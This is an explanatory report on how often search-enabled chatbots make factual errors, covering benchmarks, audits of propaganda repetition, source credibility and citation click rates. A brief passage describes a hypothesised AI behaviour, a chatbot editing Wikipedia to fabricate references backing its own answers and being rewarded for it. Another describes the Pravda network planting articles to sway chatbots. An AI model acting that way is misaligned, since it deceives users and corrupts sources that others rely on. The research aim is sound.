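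Mistakes in SimpleQA affect about 3% of its questions, so even a perfect chatbot would score only about 97%. With search on, GPT-5 is already within about two points of that limit, which leaves too little room to show whether a newer model searches better. SimpleQA can still distinguish between models that answer from memory.

Some tests of long answers have the same problem. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's report on how it tested the model), covers five models on three sets of questions. With search, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. Two of the sets come from LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. The GPT-5 models can reach error rates of around 1% on LongFact without search, so search had almost no errors to correct.

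Google's FACTS benchmark has separate parts for questions that models must answer from memory and questions that they may research online. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

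The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns does not measure the effect of search. But the best and worst models are 46 points apart when answering from memory and only 11 points apart with search, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model doesn't remember or won't guess.

Gemini was wrong or gave no answer on about a sixth of the questions with search. Hacks/Hackers took its overall score of 68.8% to mean that the best available AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time, but that score is the average of four parts, including a test of how well models describe images, on which Gemini scored only 46.1%.

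### Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT

Users mostly don't ask test questions, so OpenAI also checks answers to prompts from real conversations. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, gives error rates by claim and by answer for four models with search on. GPT-5 Main is the version that replies without reasoning at length first.

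| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For GPT-5 Thinking, the two rates are almost equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers. If errors were independent, then with seven to eight claims per answer, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. The reported 4.8% is much lower mainly because it counts only major errors. A slightly wrong date could raise the rate by claim but not the rate by answer. OpenAI's rate by answer therefore understates the share of answers that contain any error.

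News reports often confuse the share of claims that are incorrect with the share of answers that contain an error. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) took GPT-5 Main's 9.6% rate of incorrect claims to mean that roughly one in ten responses could contain a hallucination. This happens to be close to the share of the model's answers with a major error, 11.6%. For GPT-4o, the same reading would give 13% of answers, but major errors alone appeared in 20.6%.

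Only second-hand figures are available for comparing how often the same models give answers with a major error with search on and off. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable's account of OpenAI's figures, gives average rates without search of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine gives 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% for the same three models, and these appear to be the rates with search. If so, search removed between 31% (GPT-5.1) and 57% (GPT-5) of the answers with a major error. A model that makes fewer errors from memory would then not always make fewer with search, since GPT-5.1 had a lower rate than GPT-5 without search but a higher one with it.

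The error rates Aigazine reports for individual claims are much lower, at 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%. Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, but about one in seventeen of its answers had a major error. Both figures describe the model fairly.

Between the August and December figures, GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model could hardly explain both shifts, so the test must have changed, perhaps in its prompts or its grading. In the December test, which used the same method for both models, the share of incorrect claims was about a quarter lower for GPT-5.2, at 0.8%, than for GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5.2's December figure with GPT-5's 4.5% from August would make the reduction look like more than 80%.

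The grader was another language model with web access, and its mistakes matter more as the chatbot's error rate falls. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's claims are false, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones. The measured error rate would be about 2%, double the real one. If 30% of the claims were false, the same grader would produce a measured rate of 30.7%, which is close to the real one.

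### GPT-6 Astra's changing error rate

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures for conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. One is the share of new answers that contain any error, and the other is the share that repeat the error the user reported. The second is easier to judge because the grader only has to look for a mistake the user has already identified.

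Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings for quick replies with little reasoning. OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations tested are especially prone to errors.

OpenAI published a single hallucination rate for each model in its announcement of Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The first copy gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon, OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening it had restored the original ones.

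An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation would matter little for a mathematics score of 80%, but it is as large as an entire error rate of 2–4%. The improvement over Sol looks more reliable, since Sol's error rate was about three times Astra's in one version and nearly five times in the other.

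OpenAI also notes that its published scores are the best results at any reasoning setting, so a user on another setting may see more errors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin would be about 1.8 points with 500 items and 0.6 points with 5,000.

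Other developers measure errors with search off. Anthropic did so in its tests of factual hallucination on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models also come from memory alone. These figures show how much a model can recall and how readily it guesses, but not how many errors a user should expect when it searches.

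### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is a test that models with search do not come close to exhausting. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Law:** 250 questions, mostly from the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, with some modelled on bar exams.
- **Research:** 250 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have only 5 to 30.
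- **Medicine:** 250 questions based on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the British body that advises on treatments.
- **Coding:** 200 requests for programs or software libraries in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

A question about research might be how survival analysis handles patients whose outcome is unknown when a study ends. After each of the chatbot's first two replies, another language model generates a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, even when the chatbot can't search and has to cite from memory.

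In the first three fields, a judge program extracts the claims and looks up the source each one cites. It can run up to five rounds of search per claim and opens both web pages and PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and checks the claim for reference errors and content errors. A claim with either kind of error counts as a hallucination. The researchers used 100 conversations in each field and sampled five claims per answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims for each model in each field.

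Sampling a fixed number of claims from each answer keeps long answers from counting more than short ones. A model also does not improve its score by stopping at five claims.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for made-up software. A chatbot might tell the user to install a package that does not exist, import a function that a real package lacks, or call a real function with an option it does not accept. One such error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

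### What search changed in HalluHard

The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search. The rate is a share of answers for coding and a share of claims for the other fields.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
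| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The average combines two kinds of rate, so it can't be read as a share of any one thing. On the three fields with claims, search lowered Opus's error rate from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT-5.2's from 60.9% to 45.7%. Opus had a higher error rate than GPT-5.2 without search but a much lower one with it.

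Search did not help everywhere. With it, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions rose by 2.1 points, and Opus's error rate on coding rose by 3.3. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Without search, GPT-5.2's legal error rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high, so changing the reasoning effort affected the rate more than adding search did. But an improvement in law as large as the one in medicine would still have been obvious.

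For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated reference errors from content errors. A claim can have both.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search on, GPT-5.2's rates of reference errors and content errors each fell by about 22 points. This removed more than three quarters of its reference errors but less than a third of its content errors. Nearly all of its remaining hallucinations cited real papers for things the papers do not contain. Opus's content errors fell by almost two thirds, so these errors are not an unavoidable result of citing the web.

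The researchers suggest that the choice of sources explains the difference. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, which are often available only as PDFs that the models could not open from a link, so it would have had to rely on an abstract or a search extract. Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar pages, which it could read in full. For a scientist, a paper is usually the better source, so GPT-5.2 was partly penalised for citing what an expert would want. A search tool that can open PDFs might remove many of these errors without changing the model.

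HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, so these percentages do not show how many claims were false. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* nevertheless reported that Opus with search produced incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The scoring rule affects the results without search most. A model may know a medical guideline well but be unable to cite the right document from memory, so Opus's 85.6% in medicine without search mostly measures how badly it cites. The fall to 29.2% with search may therefore be due more to better citations than to more accurate medical claims.

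The Decoder contrasted the results with a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that language models no longer hallucinate. Models still hallucinated in every test described here. They got only one claim in a hundred wrong on LongFact, but about a third or a half wrong on obscure research papers.

### Longer conversations and obscure facts

Errors carry over from one answer to the next. In the three fields that require citations, models hallucinated more in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. The model's input for each new question includes its earlier answers, and it uses the mistakes in them as information. Tests with only one question per conversation can't detect this. In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole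 program to fixing one function.

More reasoning had a limited effect on errors. GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and much lower with it, but Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level of reasoning effort. With more effort, both models made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models guess. Some were about artworks and papers the researchers had invented, and others were about real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the real ones. The researchers think a few mentions of a subject in the training text are enough to make it seem familiar but not to produce a correct answer. A chatbot that searches only when a subject seems unfamiliar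 may therefore skip searches on little-known real subjects, where it most needs them.

### Audits of finished products

Most of these tests run models through a programming interface, with settings that the researchers choose. An audit of a finished product instead checks the answers that the public would get. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran such an audit on news, in which journalists from public broadcasters in many countries marked popular chatbots' answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. An answer could fail for crediting the wrong outlet even if all its facts were right, so the share of answers with a problem is not the same as the share of false answers.

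Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing a different kind of audit in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency, and balance on matters of public debate. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

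Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive subjects. Their errors were often about time or place. Some gave an old figure or policy as the current one. Others described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, which could mislead someone about their rights.

Asking the same question daily reveals errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Asking daily for 70 days would produce about seven wrong answers. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in a handful of cases, including a model that abandoned an answer it had previously given coherently. Repetition does not make up for the small number of questions, however, because seventy answers about voter ID show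 only how consistent a chatbot is on that subject.

Full Fact argues that AI companies should not assess their own products' accuracy, and the changes to Astra's figures support that. Independent audits have drawbacks too. Marking answers by hand is slow, so auditors cover fewer questions than a developer can check with an automatic grader, and they decide which subjects are important enough to include.

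### Three objections to the audits

An audit's exact percentages go out of date when developers replace the models it tested, an objection developers often raise. HalluHard's models date from 2025, and newer ones in the same families did better. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average error rate of 53.8%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. Astra's published error rate was about a third of Sol's. Current chatbots with search would probably score below 30% on HalluHard. But in August 2026, Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, with search on, was still wrong on 6.5% of the questions it answered about recently changed facts. The kinds of error that audits find last longer than the percentages. The Tow Center found misattributed news articles in 2025, and a year later HalluHard's models were still citing real sources for claims that those sources do not contain.

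Another objection is that auditors pick hard questions. HalluHard does so on purpose, as did OpenAI when it tested Astra on flagged conversations. A chatbot can have a high error rate on such questions and a low one overall. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% are obscure, with an error rate of 30%. Its overall rate is 0.9% + 3%, or 3.9%. That is close to what OpenAI reports for real conversations, but more than three quarters of the errors in this example come from the obscure questions. A lawyer or doctor who asks mainly obscure questions would see an error rate closer to 30%, so the overall rate would mislead them.

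The lack of a human baseline is a harder objection to answer. None of these audits had people research the same questions under the same conditions, so they can't show whether a chatbot makes more errors than a journalist, a librarian or someone doing a hurried web search. A baseline can change how a score looks. GopherCite's 80% on short questions, for example, was close to the 83.5% for human-written answers.

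People would also make errors on HalluHard. The two postgraduates who checked its judge disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the verdicts about content errors, even though they spent about five minutes on each claim. A useful human baseline would have to fix the time allowed as well as the questions, because a specialist given an afternoon would make far fewer errors than one given the minute or two that a chatbot takes.

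## False and planted information on the web

A chatbot that finds every good page and reports what it reads accurately will still sometimes give false answers, because some pages are wrong. Checking an answer against its sources does not catch this kind of error, because the sources contain the same error.

### Supported answers on TruthfulQA

Menick and colleagues measured the gap between supported and true answers using TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged the same GopherCite answers in two tasks. In one, they saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true and whether it was informative. The table compares GopherCite's answers, each selected as the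 best of 16, with those of Gopher, the model it was based on, which answered without sources.

| Model | Plausible and supported | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Training for supported answers brought almost no gain on TruthfulQA. Of GopherCite's answers, 59.3% were plausible and supported but only 22.4% were true, so at least 36.9% were plausible, supported and false. The fall in true answers, from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, mostly reflects fewer replies such as "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as true but uninformative. About 10% of Gopher's answers were of this kind, and almost none of GopherCite's were.

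Menick and his co-authors partly blame the requirement to quote something. On the Red Bull question, GopherCite could quote the slogan about wings, but it found no page saying that the drink does not make wings grow. It did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because some articles debunk the 10% myth. It answered "all of it" and quoted one. The raters' comments suggest that they knew some of the supported claims were not literally true, but their training had not covered such cases.

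WebGPT did improve on GPT-3, its starting model. This may be because its raters had to judge how trustworthy the sources were, while GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. But the two systems also used different models and methods, so the comparison does not prove that judging sources caused the improvement.

WebGPT still quoted some highly unreliable pages, as in its answer about making wishes come true. GPT-3, instructed to be cautious, answered "I have no comment" to that question and to 49% of the questions overall, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Nakano and colleagues suspect that WebGPT chose poor sources because these questions differ from the Reddit questions it was trained on. They suggest training it on questions chosen to mislead it and paying close attention to how raters judge the sources.

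### Why a cited page may be false

Reputable publishers make honest mistakes. In June 2025 *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au were among the outlets that carried a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, replied that its tracking data showed no flight had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gives *The Telegraph* 75 points out of 100 and News.com.au 100. The company reported that chatbots treated the claim as fact, and explained that their answers tend to reflect what is most widespread online.

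Other pages are satire or describe fiction, and the chatbot takes them literally. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters found the answer plausible and supported. GopherCite also used a comic article on palm reading to tell a user that the lines on their palm meant "you are a heartless pig", but raters marked that answer as neither plausible nor supported.

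When news breaks, false claims may spread before any reliable page corrects them. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about claims and pictures circulating online, just before it published its own fact checks. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly said the video was old.

Some people publish pages for chatbots to pick up. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its main purpose is apparently to influence chatbots' answers, since it does little to reach readers directly. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported a similar rate for claims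 from fake local news sites. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, created these sites, and the press had already exposed his activities.

Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference to support its own answers. If it happened to do this during reinforcement learning, the training would probably reinforce the behavior. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send search queries and follow links.

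### How often assistants cite unreliable sites

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how credible sources were separately from whether they supported the answers. They collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia–Ukraine war and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, three written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if by a user who already believed it.

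The researchers judged the sources using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 8,000 sites, and added their own categories for sites such as government pages. A language model then compared the claims in each answer with the pages the answer cited. The first two columns of the table are shares of the cited sources that had a rating, and the last two are shares of claims.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Claims with support | Claims with support from non-credible sources |
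|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 1.0% |

Non-credible sources were a small share of all citations, but a larger share of conversations included at least one. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site, compared with about six sources and 3.5% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable sites, but when it did, about 60% of the factual claims in the answer relied on them.

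GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 4.6% for the war in Ukraine, twice its average across topics. The researchers found that the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war, and that roughly three quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

The effect of wording was less clear. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it, but the margins of error overlap. In the 58 conversations in which GPT-5 reasoned at length, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the others. However, the model itself determined which conversations got longer reasoning, so the questions may have been different.

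Vykopal and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. The claims they used were also relatively easy to research, because each had at least one published fact check. Between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations led to fact-checking sites. An assistant would find much less information about a new falsehood.

### Chatbots and search engines on state propaganda

In July 2026 NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, tested how chatbots handle recent falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question asking whether something had happened and a leading question assuming it had. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

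One narrative concerned a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled in June. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

Some answers did only part of this, and NPR called them muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did say that it could not find official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph.

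NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting a failure only when nothing in the answer or result page challenged the falsehood. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%) and the search engines in 18 of 120 result pages (15%). Counting failures this way was lenient to both, since a muddled answer passed, as did a result page with one accurate link among several false ones. The test also covered only 15 narratives, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result noticeably.

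The chatbots seem to have had an advantage because they were better at judging what they found. Avoiding propaganda sites probably does not explain it, since they cited state media at about the same rate as the search engines listed it. Claude was a partial exception, as state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a narrative.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. The search engines did not produce a summary for every question, so there were only 62. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses still included useful context and links.

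### Why the audits disagree

In NewsGuard's own audits, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the chatbots rejected the false claim in all their other answers, the share of correct rejections also rose, from 51% to 65%.

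The disagreement comes partly from what counts as a failure. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (August 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. The chatbots in NPR's test also fell short of a full debunk about a quarter of the time, but NPR's 6.7% figure leaves out the muddled answers. In Lin and Blachez's audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which leaves a falsehood uncorrected but does not repeat it.

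The age of a claim also matters. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that the same test weeks later will probably produce different answers because reliable pages have appeared. Many of the claims tested by Vykopal and colleagues had been circulating for years, which may explain why Perplexity had the most credible sources in their study but repeated false claims 46% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit (TechBriefly, 2025).

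Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers studied false narratives with little reliable coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest, according to Abu-Fadel. The fact checks probably explain some of the difference, but fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easier to disprove.

The language of the question can change the result, because it affects which pages a search finds. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. English sometimes does worse than the local language. TechBriefly cites a test by the newspaper *Les Echos* in which Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France and its president in 58% of English answers and 31% of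 French ones.

For Full Fact's August 2026 analysis, staff recorded 39 major errors over five months, mostly about images and videos. A chatbot may understand web pages well and still fail to recognise a fake picture, which takes a different skill. The charity was collecting examples, so the count does not show how often chatbots fail. In its ten-week audit of written questions, by contrast, the chatbots repeated none of the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects.

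Some of the errors continued after Full Fact had published its corrections. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. So a published correction helps only if the chatbot finds it and connects it with the picture or footage.

The wording of a question may matter most when the falsehood is small. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, each question changed one fact about a real event, and GPT-5 usually accepted the error. NPR's leading questions instead assumed a whole event or act that fact-checkers had already disproved. A chatbot that searches for a famous falsehood is likely to find pages about it, but it may find none that address an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong number of survivors.

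### Defences against false pages

The most direct defence is to prefer sites with a good reputation. This should work best against planted pages from known networks. It doesn't protect against honest errors, as the cargo plane claim shows, and it can fail when a forger uses a reputable outlet's name, as with *Le Point*. Menick and colleagues also rejected a fixed list of trusted sites because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject.

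A strict filter would do the most harm on subjects that few well-known sites cover, because it could exclude accurate sources, such as local newspapers, that have no rating. In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, credible sources supported 81% to 87% of the assistants' claims about health, but only 53% to 67% of their claims about local issues.

A developer can also require the chatbot to find several independent sources for a claim. Suppose a page has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact. If three pages made their errors independently, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they all copied one report, the chance would still be 10%. The outlets that carried the cargo plane claim were therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent sources would have been, and millions of articles from the Pravda network may amount to a single source. The chatbot has to trace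 where a claim began, which is harder than counting pages. Requiring several sources would also delay true reports that only one journalist has.

Licensing agreements can give chatbots access to articles that publishers otherwise block. They should help most with breaking news, when reliable pages are scarce. But a licensed article can still be wrong, and the Tow Center found that chatbots misattributed even articles from publishers with such agreements. None of these audits compared the same chatbot with and without licensed articles, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

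When sources conflict, a chatbot can tell the user who is making each claim. ChatGPT, for example, was asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. Naming the source is more useful than giving only a figure or refusing, but it has to come early in the answer. Wack told NPR that a caveat after several paragraphs of disinformation is not much of a defence.

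Showing disagreement can also mislead readers if the chatbot presents a planted story and a well-documented account as equally credible. But it is also a mistake to present one view as settled when there is no consensus. Menick and colleagues suggest debate between models for some of these cases. Debate could also support claims that no page states. For example, no single quotation shows that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but the claim becomes more credible if an opposing model searches for a counterexample and finds none.

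### Who decides which sources are reliable

All these defences depend on someone judging which sources to trust. Nakano and colleagues had to write rules on this for their raters. They described the rules as difficult judgement calls, did not expect everyone to agree with them, and called for researchers from several disciplines to develop better criteria. When a developer leaves the choice to a search engine, the search company makes the judgement instead, usually without explaining how.

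Rating organisations are more open, but they have to make the same kind of choice. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings may reflect regional or cultural biases. NewsGuard rates news sites, supplied the false narratives for NPR's test and wrote the fact checks that NPR used to mark the answers. That is a minor concern where the evidence is strong, as it is on who shelled a monastery, but a larger one in disputes over policy or history.

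Governments can also influence the choice by restricting what a chatbot may discuss, as the refusals by Chinese chatbots suggest, or by controlling much of what a search can find in a given language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when the questions were in Chinese. The same pattern appeared in other countries with little media freedom. A chatbot that accepts whatever appears on most pages in a language would therefore give the most influence to governments that control their press.

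Developers could at least publish the ratings and rules they use, so that outsiders can challenge them. They could also have the chatbot judge the evidence for each claim instead of relying only on the site's reputation. For example, a state news agency is a good source for what its government announced, but a poor one for whether the announcement is true.

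## What readers do with cited answers

Developers add citations partly so that readers can catch the errors that remain in an answer. To catch one, a reader has to open the source and notice that it does not match the claim. Citations can also make readers less likely to catch errors, because a reader may take a link as proof and believe the claim without checking.

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues feared that people would rely too much on WebGPT's answers, since people tend to trust automated systems more than they should (automation bias). WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because they had citations.

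### Errors multiplied by belief

An error does harm only if someone believes it, so a rough measure of the harm is

harm = number of errors × chance that a reader believes an error

Suppose a chatbot without search makes 100 errors and readers believe 40% of them, which produces 40 false beliefs. If search halves the errors to 50 but citations raise the share that readers believe to 80%, readers still end up with 40 false beliefs. If that share rose only to 50%, they would end up with 25.

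Readers can't believe more than 100% of the errors they see, so if they already believed more than half, halving the number of errors must reduce the harm. But the share they believe could also rise regardless of links, if search mostly removes glaring errors and leaves the ones that are harder to notice.

### How often readers open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on one of the Overview's sources in about 1% of visits to those pages and on an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results when there was no Overview.

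The 1% is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the Overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Still, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the same data, 88% of the Overviews gave readers at least three sources to open. Xu and his co-authors later found an unsupported claim in 58% of Overviews. At a click rate of 1%, readers of 1,000 Overviews would see about 580 with an unsupported claim and open a source for about six of them.

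Other studies give different rates, mainly because they count different things. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which one top-performing page had 4,238 clicks from 610,775 link displays, or 0.69%. That is a rate per link, so the rate for an answer with several links would be higher. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reports a user study in which people clicked links inside Overviews 7.4% of the time on desktop and 19% on phones.

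Even people asked to judge accuracy seldom click the references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

People report checking more often than these figures suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Their most common method was to look up more information online rather than open the chatbot's sources. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern in a search task that tracked people's browsing, where only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened came from the chatbot's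 links. Citations therefore seem to play a small part in checking, and low click rates don't mean that nobody checks.

Trust in a publisher can also stop people from clicking. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which about a third of users felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about as many felt the same if they completely distrusted it. Those who skipped the link because they trusted the source would miss any content errors. Habit may matter too. About a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month stopped at its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users.

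### Whether links raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found the cited pages by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so the model had not used them. For some participants, they substituted links from other people's questions.

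Citations raised trust significantly, even when the links were random, though random links raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and just holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

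People who checked the citations also trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. The study didn't measure whether the answers were true, so we can't tell how much of the added trust was misplaced. Still, a random link is no good reason to trust an answer, and Search Arena's users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as those with supporting ones.

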